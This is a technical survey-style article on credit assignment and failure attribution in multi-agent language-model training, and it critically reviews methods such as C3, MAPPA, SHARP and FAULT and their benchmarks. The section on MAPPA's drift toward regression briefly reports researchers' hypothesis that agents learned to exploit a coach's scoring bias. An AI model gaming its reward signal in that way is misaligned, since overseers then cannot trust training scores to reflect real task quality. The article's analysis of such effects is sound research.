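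Removing an agent also changes what its teammates read. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses removal to assign credit in a method called CCPO. Suppose a solver succeeds 60% of the time with a typical plan from the planner, 50% with one particular plan and 20% with no plan. Removal gives that particular plan +30 points of credit, although it is 10 points worse than what the planner usually writes. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that removal shifts the credit of every alternative message at that point by the same amount, and that more rollouts do not reduce the shift. The plans therefore keep their ranking, but comparisons between the planner and other agents can be wrong.

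### Why a transcript may not be enough

Zhang's survey gives two results about when the effect of an action can be known. The first applies when a researcher restores exactly the same state before each alternative and uses the same later policy, time limit, success test and treatment of randomness. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the effect of taking one action instead of the other under those conditions. The same action can have a different effect if the later policy changes or if it is compared with a different alternative.

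The second result concerns learning from text alone. In this example, the agent takes action 1 when a fair coin lands heads and action 0 when it lands tails, and the agent always succeeds. The transcript does not record the toss. The table shows two worlds that fit these observations. Only the outcomes in bold occur.

| Hidden coin | World A, action 1 | World A, action 0 | World B, action 1 | World B, action 0 |
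|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | **Success** | Failure | **Success** | Success |
| Tails | Success | **Success** | Failure | **Success** |

In world A, action 1 succeeds whatever the coin shows and action 0 succeeds half the time, so choosing action 1 raises the success rate by 50 points. In world B, choosing action 1 lowers the rate by 50 points. The two worlds produce identical transcripts, so no scorer, however capable, can determine from any number of them whether action 1 helps or harms.

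The hidden variable could be a file on disk, an expired login or a web page that has changed since the agent visited it. Zhang adds that feeding a transcript back into a model does not restore the model's exact internal state or the state of the outside world. Researchers should therefore repeat nominally identical runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

By this standard, scores from critics, language-model judges and the probability ratios of Oh and colleagues are all predictions of credit, unless someone has checked them against real alternatives. Such predictions can still be useful, especially when the log contains everything that matters. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) that models can find errors much more accurately when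 they have complete execution traces.

### Running the alternative

C3, the method of Chen and colleagues, carries out the comparison instead of predicting it. It values one message as follows:

1. The software restores the team to the point just before the message.
2. The same agent writes several alternative messages from the same context.
3. After each alternative, the rest of the team continues to the end several times.
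4. The credit for a message is its average reward minus the average reward of the other alternatives.

With $n$ alternatives and equal numbers of continuations, the credit for message $j$ is

$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \hat Q_k$$

where $\hat Q_j$ is the average reward after message $j$. Suppose a planner writes four plans and the team continues four times from each, succeeding 4, 2, 2 and 0 times. The credits are +0.67, 0, 0 and −0.67.

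This works only if the recorded trace contains everything that affects what happens next. Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the trace records all relevant tool results, memories and routing decisions, the software can restore them. If something is truly random, the software can draw it again, which adds noise but no bias. If anything else remains hidden, C3's guarantee does not apply. The condition holds in their experiments because every agent reads only the task, fixed instructions and earlier messages. For a team like MAPPA's, whose agents pass files to each other, the software would also have to restore those files.

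The credits are exact only on average. With four alternatives and four continuations each, the noise in one credit has a standard deviation of 0.29 if every alternative succeeds half the time, so a credit of +0.3 could easily be due to chance. This noise does not depend on the number of agents, but a longer workflow has more messages to evaluate. At 16 continuations per message, a workflow with ten messages needs 160 continuations per task, although each one reruns only the part after the message.

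C3 also lets researchers check a scorer against real alternatives. On a two-agent mathematics team, Chen and colleagues ranked alternative messages using 16 continuations of each, and used this ranking as the reference. C3's ranking from four continuations had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A critic trained on the same rollouts predicted the ranking much less accurately, with a correlation of 0.29. The comparison covers only one critic on one small team, but it directly measures what a per-action score is supposed to capture.

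### How often do models name the right culprit?

Most tests of blame use logs that people have labeled. The best-known collection is Who&When, from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 184 logs of failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems to answer questions requiring research and tool use. An algorithm designed the systems behind 126 of the logs, which average 9 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system, and average 29 steps.

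A step is a decisive error if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. When a log has several, the earliest gets the label. The formal definition also makes the later steps correct, so the label depends on whether the team could still have succeeded from there, while C3 measures how often the team actually would. Three experts applied the definition by studying the logs, which took about 84 hours in total. Each was unsure of 15–30% of their labels, and they settled these by discussion.

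Zhang and colleagues asked language models to find the errors in a log by reading it all at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly halving it. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the decisive step.

Models have improved considerably since then. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, run a 27-billion-parameter language model over a log and train a smaller network on its internal activations to rank the steps. The training data are 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful rollouts from a separate collection. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a language model work from a graph of influences within the log. Zheng and colleagues prompt several recent models. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, calculate the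 accuracy of always choosing the first, middle or last step, whatever the log contains, to show how well position alone performs.

| Method | Decisive step, algorithm-generated logs | Decisive step, hand-crafted logs |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed position | 16% | 12% |
| Best original result (2025) | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| AgenTracer, a trained 8-billion-parameter model | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |
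| Influence graphs with Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 46.0% | 39.3% |

The figures in the last two rows appear to come from about half the data, including 28 hand-crafted logs, so one log changes the hand-crafted figure by 3.6 points. Even so, the best systems now find the exact step in about half of the short logs and a third of the long ones. They are better at naming the agent at fault. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 71.2% of the algorithm-generated logs with influence graphs, and in 82.1% of the 28 hand-crafted logs with simple prompting.

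Oh and colleagues also tested their progress advantage, a general score for every action, on Who&When by checking whether the lowest-scoring step was the decisive error. Without any training for the task, it came close to AgenTracer on the hand-crafted logs, which suggests an accuracy of about one in five.

A model can answer poorly even when it has the relevant information. Zheng and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the internal activations of smaller models. For one with 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the decisive step in 47.6% of the algorithm-generated logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. However, only the classifier had learned from Who&When labels, so part of the gap may come from learning how these experts assign blame.

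### High scores on easier tests

ReCast reaches 91.4% on Who&When Pro, a newer collection in which researchers insert an error into a run and so know where it is. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the collection's single-agent runs because attribution on them is nearly saturated. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows why such figures can mislead. In logs from one of the agent systems, the inserted error was nearly always the last step with written reasoning, because the agent continued without reasoning afterwards. A rule that picked that step without reading the text was right 99.7% of the time.

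Xu and Gao trained two small language models on these labels. The models found at least 99.7% of the errors, but this rate fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the labels, dropped by 9 points or less. A scorer trained on inserted errors may therefore learn to recognize traces of the insertion and then blame the wrong steps in ordinary rollouts.

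Natural failures pose a different problem because many have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif studied 596 failures by agents serving simulated airline and retail customers. They replayed each failure to look for an action after which the goal could no longer be reached, and found one in only 11.1% of cases. In most of the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible. By convention, such failures are labeled at the point where the agent gave up.

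A judge that doesn't know this convention looks worse than it is. A language model's accuracy on one set of airline failures rose from 41% to 85% when Naagarajan and Streif told it that giving up counted as the decisive step. A rule that always named the last step was right 88% of the time.

Other failures contain too many errors for a single label. In another collection, TRAIL, 81.1% of the 143 logs contained more than one labeled error, and the average was four. If only one error per log counted as the correct answer, a judge that named a different real error would get no credit.

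### Does FAULT penalize the right steps?

Zhu and colleagues tested where FAULT's penalties fall in failed ALFWorld rollouts. They had a separate language-model judge mark the decisive error in each rollout, then ranked the rollout's steps by penalty size and calculated the mean reciprocal rank. This metric averages a score over rollouts, where the score is 1 if the marked step has the largest penalty, 1/2 if it has the second largest, 1/3 for the third largest, and so on.

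FAULT scored 0.494, compared with 0.303 for GiGPO and 0.266 for a random order. GiGPO's step scores were thus only slightly better than random at locating the error the judge marked as decisive, while FAULT's were much better. But the judge was another language model, so the test measures agreement between two models. Nobody corrected the marked steps and reran the task to see whether it then succeeded. FAULT's diagnoser was also trained on a language model's diagnoses, so it and the judge may misidentify errors in the same ways.

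### Does it matter for scoring every action?

Identifying one decisive error is harder than giving useful scores. A judge that must identify one step out of 29 gets no credit for scoring the other 28 sensibly, while training uses all the scores and averages them over many rollouts.

A scorer can label most decisions correctly and still miss the first mistake in most failures. Suppose a scorer labels each decision in the ten-decision task correctly 80% of the time, and we blame the first decision it labels as wrong. This finds the first mistake in 49% of failures. At 61% label accuracy, where the labels are no more informative than the outcome, it does so in 27% of failures. Longer tasks widen the gap between label accuracy and success at finding the first mistake. If an agent makes 29 decisions and gets each one right 95% of the time, a scorer with 80% label accuracy finds the first mistake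 in 22% of failures.

Scores could therefore still be useful despite results like those on Who&When, but these results do not show that they are. The calculation assumes random errors, and accuracy alone does not show whether a judge errs systematically, for instance by regularly blaming the agent whose script crashed when the crash happened because an earlier agent left out a file. The benchmarks also contain only failures, while a scorer used in training has to judge actions in successful rollouts too.

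GiGPO offers some evidence that a training signal can help without finding the decisive error. Zhu and colleagues found that its penalties were barely better than random at identifying that error, yet the 4-billion-parameter agent they trained with GiGPO succeeded on 73.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 49.3% when trained with GRPO. GiGPO compares actions taken in the same situation, so it can favor the better of two acceptable actions.

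The most direct test of a per-action scorer is to check whether it ranks alternative actions in the same order as the outcomes of real continuations from those actions. Chen and colleagues tested their critic this way. The test needs no human labels, doesn't require a single action or agent to be at fault, and works for successful rollouts as well as failed ones. Researchers could test a coach like MAPPA's in the same way if they can restore the team's files along with its messages.

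## What happened when teams of agents were trained this way?

MAPPA is the most direct test of per-action scoring in a team. Li and colleagues trained one team on competition mathematics and another on data-science problems. Both teams improved, by a reported 4 to 18 percentage points. But no comparable team was trained on the outcome alone, so the results are much weaker evidence about credit assignment than about whether training a team with per-action scores can work at all.

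### What the coach sees and rewards

Each team has three agents. They start as copies of the same model and then train separately, so one agent can specialize without making another worse. A coach model from Google's Gemini family, much stronger than the agents, scores each action from 0 to 10. It has no access to its earlier scores, and it gets the correct answer or the test results only when scoring the last agent's last action.

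The coach therefore can't work backwards from the final result to score the data engineer, so it checks the engineer's output against a list of files the engineer must save. *How to finetune any multiagent system on any task*, a blog post on MAPPA, works through the missing-file example and gives the data engineer 3 out of 10, the modeler 8 and the analyst 6. According to the post, the coach can assign these scores by checking what each agent produced, without counterfactual reasoning.

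A coach can also detect mistakes that don't cause a missing file. In one training run, a data engineer agent was preparing health records for a model that predicts strokes. Its code set the list of columns to process before creating two new features, so the software would have dropped both features. The coach identified this bug and gave the action 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reward for finishing the task would not have singled it out. Li and colleagues print four such evaluations but do not measure how often the coach is right.

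### Mathematics

In the mathematics team, a problem solver drafts a solution, a code executor can check it by running Python, and a verifier gives the final answer. The software cuts off each output, including the agent's private reasoning, at about 4,000 tokens.

Li and colleagues trained the team on 512 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 1983 to 2024. They tested it on 30 AIME problems from 2025 and 32 problems from the somewhat easier American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). After every four updates, the team attempted each test problem four times. One version of the team used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and another used a model with 1.5 billion.

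The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of correct answers. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how much of each gain could come from picking the best checkpoint.

| Team and test | Before training | Best checkpoint | Gain in points | Possible gain from selection alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, AIME | 59 of 120 (49.2%) | 80 of 120 (66.7%) | 17.5 | up to 9 |
| 4B, AMC | 100 of 128 (78.1%) | 110 of 128 (85.9%) | 7.8 | up to 7 |
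| 1.5B, AIME | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 35 of 120 (29.2%) | 5.0 | up to 8 |
| 1.5B, AMC | 78 of 128 (60.9%) | 100 of 128 (78.1%) | 17.2 | up to 9 |
| 4B with limited context, AIME | 45 of 120 (37.5%) | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 5.8 | up to 9 |
| 4B with limited context, AMC | 93 of 128 (72.7%) | 98 of 128 (76.6%) | 3.9 | up to 8 |

For each test, Li and colleagues report the highest accuracy that any checkpoint reached, and they acknowledge that this may make the results look too good. A run of 106 updates has about 26 checkpoints. Even if training changed nothing, the best of 26 would, by luck, score on average about two standard deviations above the team's true accuracy. The column is calculated as if all the answers were independent, so it overstates this effect if the team always solves some problems and never solves others.

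The larger model's gain on AIME and the smaller model's gain on AMC are each about twice as large as selection could explain. The other four gains are close to or below what luck could produce. Each result comes from a single training run, so another run might have ended differently.

During training, the larger model's code executor began running code much more often, and all three agents wrote shorter responses. Shorter responses are less likely to hit the token limit, and the coach is instructed to consider whether the agent stayed within that limit. Some of the gain may therefore come from finishing within the limit, which the model could also learn from an outcome reward. The smaller model's behavior hardly changed by these measures, yet it improved on AMC.

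In the limited-context run, only the problem solver saw the problem, and each later agent saw only the previous agent's output. Even at its best checkpoint, the trained team scored lower on both tests than the untrained team with full context, so training helped less than giving the agents the missing information would have.

### Data science

Li and colleagues trained and tested the data-science team on tasks from DSBench, a collection of problems in the style of Kaggle's machine-learning competitions. They used 64 tasks for training and six for testing, with four attempts at each. Four of the test tasks involved predicting a category (classification) and two involved predicting a number (regression). An attempt appears to count as a success if the software can score its predictions, however accurate they are.

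| | Before training | Best checkpoint (44 updates) | End of training (84 updates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All successes | 12 of 24 (50.0%) | 16 of 24 (66.7%) | 14 of 24 (58.3%) |
| Classification successes | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Regression successes | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Mean absolute error in successful regression attempts | 7.1% | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy in successful classification attempts | 69.0% | 88.9% | 88.9% |

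The headline gain of 16.7 points is a rise from 12 successes to 16, which had fallen back to 14 by the end. The team took the test after every second update, so the best result is the highest of about 42 scores. By the same calculation as before, picking the highest score alone could produce a gain of up to 22 points, so the rise is not enough to show that the team improved.

MAPPA's claim that quality improved "by up to 47%" also depends on these few attempts. The figure refers to the fall in mean absolute error in regression, from 23.2% to 12.3%, when every failed attempt is counted as an error of 50%. Two extra successes would have reduced this error to about 12.5%, a fall of 46%, even if successful attempts had been no more accurate than before. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from two more attempts producing a usable result.

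The predictions themselves may also have improved. Accuracy in successful classification attempts rose by 20 points, and the regression error kept falling after the best checkpoint. But the accuracy figures come from seven attempts before training and nine afterwards, possibly on a different mix of tasks, so they are not directly comparable.

### The drift toward regression

Between the best checkpoint and the end of training, classification fell back to its starting level while regression kept its gains. Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the coach's scores. On average, the coach scored every agent higher on regression tasks than on classification tasks:

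| Regression score minus classification score | Data engineer | Modeler | Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | +1.15 | +0.51 | +1.80 |
| Best checkpoint | +1.40 | +1.06 | +1.17 |
| End of training | +1.67 | +1.02 | +0.77 |

The researchers hypothesize that the agents learned to exploit the coach's preference for regression. According to the blog post, nobody programmed this preference.

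The scores do not establish that the coach was biased. The untrained team succeeded more often at regression (5 of 8 attempts) than at classification (7 of 16), so an unbiased coach might also have scored its regression work higher. The coach's instructions also cap the analyst's score according to the quality of the predictions, with separate thresholds for each kind of task. The worst classification results can earn at most 3 points and the worst regression results at most 4. To test for bias, researchers would have to compare scores for equally good work.

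It is also unclear how the agents could exploit such a preference, since they don't choose their tasks. If the coach adds one point to every action on a regression task, the agent gets that point whatever it does. The bonus acts like a badly chosen baseline, which makes the updates noisier but does not change their average direction. However, because MAPPA adds up later scores, the bonus would slightly favor taking more turns. The noise could still do harm because MAPPA compares actions across all the tasks in a batch, so reasonable work on a classification task may get a negative advantage when regression scores are higher. With only two rollouts per task, such errors may not average out quickly.

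Subtracting the average score for each kind of task would remove the constant gap, and a run with this change would show whether the gap caused the drift. There may also have been little drift to explain, since classification successes fell by two out of 16 attempts.

Li and colleagues proposed instead giving the coach access to its scoring history so that it can detect when it favors one kind of task. *Agent-as-a-Coach* (2026) develops this idea by making the coach an agent with tools, a lasting memory and running statistics on its scores. Before scoring, the coach can look up its past scores for each kind of task, and it can write notes to correct itself later.

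In a preliminary experiment with the same kind of data-science team, performance on classification and regression moved in opposite directions. *Agent-as-a-Coach* interprets this as the coach rebalancing the training and argues that a coach without memory could not produce the pattern. That conclusion is too strong, because results on small test sets fluctuate by chance, and classification had already worsened while regression error fell under MAPPA's memoryless coach. Alternating gains and losses also don't show that the team improved overall.

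### What MAPPA shows about credit assignment

The MAPPA paper and its appendices compare the trained team only with the untrained team. They report no run in which the same team trained on the final result alone. The two large gains in mathematics therefore suggest that training with a coach can improve a team, but they do not show that scoring each action was the reason.

At least three other things could have contributed to the team's improvement. Practice on 512 AIME problems might have helped with any sensible reward. The coach's scores might also have conveyed mathematical knowledge, since a much stronger model can often judge whether a solution is right without seeing the answer. The verifier also received a form of outcome reward, because the coach had the correct answer when scoring the verifier's final action.

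Three further training runs would help to separate these explanations:

- Give every action the final result as its reward. This would show what the coach adds to ordinary outcome training.
- Have the coach read the whole rollout and give it one score. This would keep the coach's knowledge but remove the credit for single actions.
- Keep the coach's scores but shuffle them among the actions of each rollout. If the team learned just as well, it would not matter which action got which score.

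Researchers could run another test without further training by putting the untrained problem solver and code executor back into the trained team, one at a time. In MAPPA, an agent's advantage includes only its own scores, so the verifier's knowledge of the answer never reaches the other two agents. If the team did worse with the untrained problem solver, that would show the coach had taught the trained one something useful without being given the answer.

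Li and colleagues say MAPPA can work without correct answers, but both experiments supplied them for the last action. They also expect weaker models to work as coaches, with noisier scores, but they did not try one. The paper names Gemini 2.5 Pro as the coach for the data-science run in the main text but Gemini 3 Pro in an appendix, which makes it harder to judge how strong a coach the result required.

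### Teams trained with and without individual credit

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) includes a comparison that MAPPA lacks. The paper introduces SHARP, a method for training a team in which a planner splits a question into parts and workers search the web for answers. The planner and workers share one 8-billion-parameter model and differ only in their instructions. Each agent's reward combines the team's result, its own contribution to that result and a small bonus for valid tool calls.

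SHARP measures a worker's contribution by hiding the worker's report and having the team answer again. The credit is +1 if the team was right only with the report, −1 if it was right only without it, and 0 otherwise. The planner gets a share of its workers' average positive credit. This calculation is a difference reward, which removes one agent from the full team. It is simpler than the Shapley value, after which the method is named.

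One question asked what share of the world's Jews in 1931 belonged to the group that makes up most of modern Jewry. With the worker's report, the team correctly answered 92%. Without it, the planner guessed 85%, so the worker earned positive credit. Another question asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker accurately reported that no formal parties existed then. Without this report, the planner gave the expected answer, "Democratic-Republican", so the paper classifies the worker as harmful. Rerunning the team without a worker's report correctly measures the worker's effect on the result, but it can penalize an accurate report when the expected answer is dubious.

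SHARP's reported gains are 23.66% over single agents and 14.05% over other teams. Both are relative gains over an average of several systems, and each average includes one untrained system. The best comparison system was MATPO, which trains a planner and workers on a shared outcome reward. SHARP averaged 32.56% on four sets of questions, 1.75 points above MATPO's 30.81%.

The most informative test compared training with and without individual credit for the planner and the workers. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, accuracy was 47.00% with no individual credit, 47.60% with credit for the planner only, 48.00% with credit for the workers only and 50.76% with both. The gain from using both equals seven or eight of the 200 test questions. Calculating the credit nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds.

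Mo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MATPO-PR*, made a similar comparison with rewards for intermediate steps. Each time a worker reports back, the planner tries to answer the question with the information collected so far, and it earns a reward if the answer is correct. The software removes these trial answers before the rollout continues, so they do not affect it. The training algorithm then adds up the intermediate rewards and uses them alongside the final one. Mo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on MuSiQue and tested it on three other sets of questions:

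| Test | Single agent, outcome reward | Team, outcome reward | Team, intermediate rewards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA-text | 33.89% | 36.89% | 40.90% |
| WebWalkerQA | 28.97% | 30.29% | 33.09% |
| FRAMES | 57.34% | 62.14% | 64.20% |

The intermediate rewards added 2 to 4 points in each case. Of these experiments, this is the closest to a controlled test of step rewards in a team, because both versions use the same kind of team and the same training questions. However, Mo and colleagues note that results vary over time because the search service changes, and they do not report repeated training runs. The intermediate rewards also add information, because the software checks an answer against the correct one after every report. The gain may come from these extra checks as well as from dividing credit better.

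Once the planner can answer the question, every further report earns another of these rewards, even if it adds nothing. Rewarding only the change from a wrong answer to a right one would avoid this.

### Training the sub-agents or leaving them alone

SHARP and MATPO-PR each use a single model to play every role. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained separate models for a main agent and a sub-agent, as MAPPA does. Their method, M-GRPO, compares each agent only with its own performance in other rollouts of the same task. The main agent may call the sub-agent any number of times, so the software randomly duplicates or drops calls until every rollout has eight calls.

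The sub-agent gets one reward per call, which covers everything it does before it reports back. Half of the reward depends on a language model's judgment of how well the sub-agent did the subtask, 40% on whether the team's final answer was correct and 10% on the format. Hong and colleagues call the balance between the first two crucial. Too much weight on the final answer would penalize good work when the main agent fails, while too much on the judgment would reward work that does not help the team.

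Hong and colleagues compared three setups on difficult search questions. Training both agents worked best, training only the main agent came second, and a single agent with all the search tools came last. Training both also beat training only the main agent on three public benchmarks throughout the run. They presented these results as curves and averaged the benchmark scores over three test runs, not three training runs.

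The comparison shows that training the sub-agent helped, but not whether the judge's score contributed. Hong and colleagues did not train a sub-agent on the team's result and format alone, and they did not try other weights.

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, took the opposite approach. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training an orchestrator, an agent that creates sub-agents and assigns them parallel tasks. Only the orchestrator learns, while the sub-agents are fixed earlier versions of the model. Zhang's survey of agent teams calls this the most openly documented industrial example of a trained orchestrator among the works it covers.

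Moonshot's stated reason is the difficulty of assigning credit. A correct final answer does not mean that every sub-agent worked well, and a wrong one does not mean that they all failed. With the sub-agents frozen, the training algorithm treats their reports like the results of any other tool and never has to decide which of them deserved a reward. The orchestrator's reward is

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

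Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures the quality of the final result. $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it may learn to do everything itself. $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards subtasks that sub-agents complete, which discourages the orchestrator from creating many pointless sub-agents. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the final result.

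Training also limits the number of "critical steps", which include the orchestrator's steps but only those of the longest-running sub-agent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three sub-agents that need 4, 6 and 10 steps, the total is 11 critical steps instead of 21. Splitting a task therefore reduces the count only if it shortens the longest branch.

Freezing the sub-agents removes the need to divide credit among agents. But the orchestrator may make many decisions in a rollout, and the formula gives a single reward for all of them, so it doesn't separate the good decisions from the bad. Frozen sub-agents also can't learn from their mistakes or adapt to the orchestrator's instructions.

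Moonshot reports that on tasks that require collecting many pieces of information, the system had an F1 score, which combines completeness and accuracy, of 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent. It was also up to 4.5 times faster. Moonshot does not compare the system with one whose sub-agents were also trained. Hong and colleagues made that comparison on a much smaller model and found that the team with the frozen sub-agent did worse.

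## How much training does per-action scoring save?

Li and colleagues argue that MAPPA greatly improves sample efficiency because the number of training signals grows with the number of actions. Their team of mathematics agents gets roughly 3 to 9 scores per rollout, where an outcome reward would give one. But the amount of training saved also depends on how accurate the scores are. Nine accurate scores may help more than nine further rollouts, but misleading scores can do harm. To measure the saving, researchers have to train the same agent with and without the scores and compare how much training each version needs to reach the same success rate. Li and colleagues do not make this comparison, so they have not measured the gain they claim.

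Other researchers have made such comparisons, but they count different things:

- rollouts
- environment steps, the actions the agent takes in those rollouts
- gradient updates, the adjustments to the model, or the number of actions the algorithm uses for them
- wall-clock time, the hours a run takes on given hardware
- labels, the judgments a scorer needs before the agent's training begins
- the scorer's own cost, in computation or money, while the agent trains

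A method can save one of these and spend more of another.

### Savings in other units

*AgentPRM* reports the best-known figure, a more than eightfold gain in compute efficiency. This gain applies after training, when an agent attempts a task several times and a scorer picks the best attempt. Averaged over three tasks with a 3-billion-parameter agent, AgentPRM's scorer matched the results of other scorers with about an eighth as much sampling.

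AgentPRM also used fewer tokens to label the scorer's training data. Labeling with repeated continuations took 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop, 2.8 times as many on the grid-world game BabyAI and 1.5 times as many on mathematics problems, and it produced worse scorers. In the paper's one experiment that trained an agent on the scores, the agent learned faster and more steadily than with rewards from other scorers, but the paper shows this only in learning curves and gives no ratio for the speedup.

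*CARL* (2025) reduces gradient updates by training only on actions taken in critical situations. It uses the agent's uncertainty to find these situations and explores several continuations from them. Zhang reports that CARL matched a version with full updates while using 72% fewer gradient updates, but warns that this does not imply a similar reduction in rollouts. In CARL's own ablation, the full method appears to have trained on 52% fewer actions than a version that used every action, but to have generated 23% more. It also performed slightly better, scoring 58.4 against 57.5 on one measure.

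When the environment is slow, it makes sense to do more computation per interaction. In *ANDROID COACH*, Gan, Ding and colleagues (2026) train agents to operate Android phones in an emulator, where interaction takes about 1.7 times as long as loading and running the model. At each screen, the agent proposes several actions but executes only one. A critic estimates the value of each proposed action, so each screen yields several training examples.

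Gan and colleagues report 1.4 times the training efficiency of PPO (a standard method that trains a critic) and GRPO at the same success rate. On two benchmarks, their method raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model by 7.5 and 8.3 points, compared with 2.9 and 5.4 for GRPO. A complete account of the savings would also include the roughly 20,000 labeled steps first needed for the scorer that helps train the critic.

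### One experiment, several savings

Fan and colleagues ran the most informative comparison for a single agent. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld with GRPO, with GiGPO, and with GRPO plus DM-PRM's step scores. Each method had three runs of 150 iterations, with 128 rollouts per iteration, and all three methods used the same sequences of games.

| | GRPO | GiGPO | GRPO with DM-PRM |
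|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations to reach 80% success | not within 150 | 120 | 70 |
| Rollouts up to that point | more than 19,200 | 15,360 | 8,960 |
| Environment steps in a full run | 747,000 | 633,000 | 481,000 |
| Hours for a full run (one set of games) | 69.9 | 61.7 | 59.9 |
| Payment to the scoring service | none | none | $19 |

The agent trained with step scores needed 42% fewer rollouts than GiGPO to reach an 80% success rate. The success rates come from tests of 128 episodes every ten iterations, so the exact point at which each method reached 80% is uncertain.

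Over a full run, all three methods generate the same number of rollouts. DM-PRM still used 36% fewer environment steps than GRPO, because its agent learned to finish tasks sooner. Its training time was only 8–14% shorter than GRPO's, depending on the set of games, and 3–8% shorter than GiGPO's. Rollouts run in parallel, so a few failures that last all 50 steps can probably delay a whole iteration.

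### A lead that shrinks during training

The size of the gain also depends on when training stops. The table gives success rates on 420 test episodes in the same kind of rooms the agents trained in. The figures for 60 iterations come from single runs, and those for 150 are averages over three runs.

| | After 60 iterations | After 150 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.1% | 66.3% |
| GiGPO | 44.3% | 86.3% |
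| GRPO with DM-PRM | 72.1% | 90.0% |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 80.7% | 91.3% |

Adding DM-PRM's step scores to GRPO raises its final result by 23.7 points (95% interval 17.3 to 30.3), which is strong evidence that the scores helped. Compared with GiGPO, the scores mainly make learning faster. GRPO with DM-PRM leads GiGPO by 28 points after 60 iterations but by less than 4 at the end, and the interval for that final difference includes zero. The lead is clearer in unfamiliar rooms.

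DM-PRM also adds less to methods that already compare individual steps. By the end of training, it had raised GiGPO's success rate by 4.9 points and GraphGPO's by 5.5, though Fan and colleagues trained GraphGPO without DM-PRM only once on ALFWorld. A large part of DM-PRM's gain over GRPO could therefore also have come from step comparisons that take less compute.

In WebShop, GRPO with step scores from DM-PRM ended at an average of 72.2% over three runs, and GRPO alone ended at 59.1% over two. The agent trained with step scores had passed 59.1% by halfway through training. GiGPO averaged 66.1%, but its runs had a standard deviation of 7.6 points, so how it compares with DM-PRM is less certain.

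The usual WebShop setup does not separate training goals from test goals. Fan and colleagues found that 91% of the validation goals also occurred in training, and repeated the comparison on 500 goals the agents had not trained on. In single runs, DM-PRM's lead again shrank, from about 20 points after 25 and 50 iterations to 7.8 points at the end (77.0% against 69.2%).

The setup can affect success almost as much as per-action scoring does. In a different codebase, which gives the agent a fuller description of each page, GRPO alone reached 65.8% success in WebShop, 6.7 points more than in the main experiment. Adding DM-PRM still raised success to 74.9%.

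DM-PRM gets no more feedback from the environment than GRPO, which also uses the outcome in the log given to the decision model. But the decision model's instructions and training add outside knowledge, which replaces some of the experience the agent would otherwise need. The $19 is the cost of using the decision model and excludes the cost of creating it.

### More usable groups

FAULT also learns from groups that give GRPO no signal. Zhu and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter agents from the same checkpoint and found a usable signal in 95% of ALFWorld groups with FAULT, 72% with GiGPO and 41% with GRPO. They counted a signal as usable if the gap between the group's highest and lowest credit exceeded 5% of the method's average gap in groups with both successes and failures, so even a weak signal could count.

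They therefore also calculated an index that accounts for the size of the gaps. An index of 1 would mean that the average signal across all groups was as strong as the average across mixed groups. GRPO scored 0.419, GiGPO 0.421 and FAULT 0.821. Same-outcome groups contributed 0.449 to FAULT's index but only 0.063 to GiGPO's. The comparison with FAULT is approximate because Zhu and colleagues measured penalties for FAULT but advantages for the other methods.

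GiGPO and GRPO have almost the same index, but GiGPO's final success on ALFWorld was 9 points higher than GRPO's. Counting usable groups therefore leaves out much of what makes a training signal good. GiGPO probably benefits mainly from distinguishing between actions within the mixed groups, which GRPO can also use, but only coarsely.

The next table shows the final results for the 4-billion-parameter model. Like FAULT's agent, the "prepared" agents started from a checkpoint that had already learned to diagnose errors.

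| | ALFWorld success | WebShop task score | Search questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3% | 67.8 | 39.7% |
| GiGPO | 73.9% | 68.5 | 40.8% |
| GRPO, prepared | 71.6% | 82.2 | 45.7% |
| GiGPO, prepared | 80.6% | 83.5 | 46.5% |
| FAULT | 91.0% | 88.5 | 43.8% |

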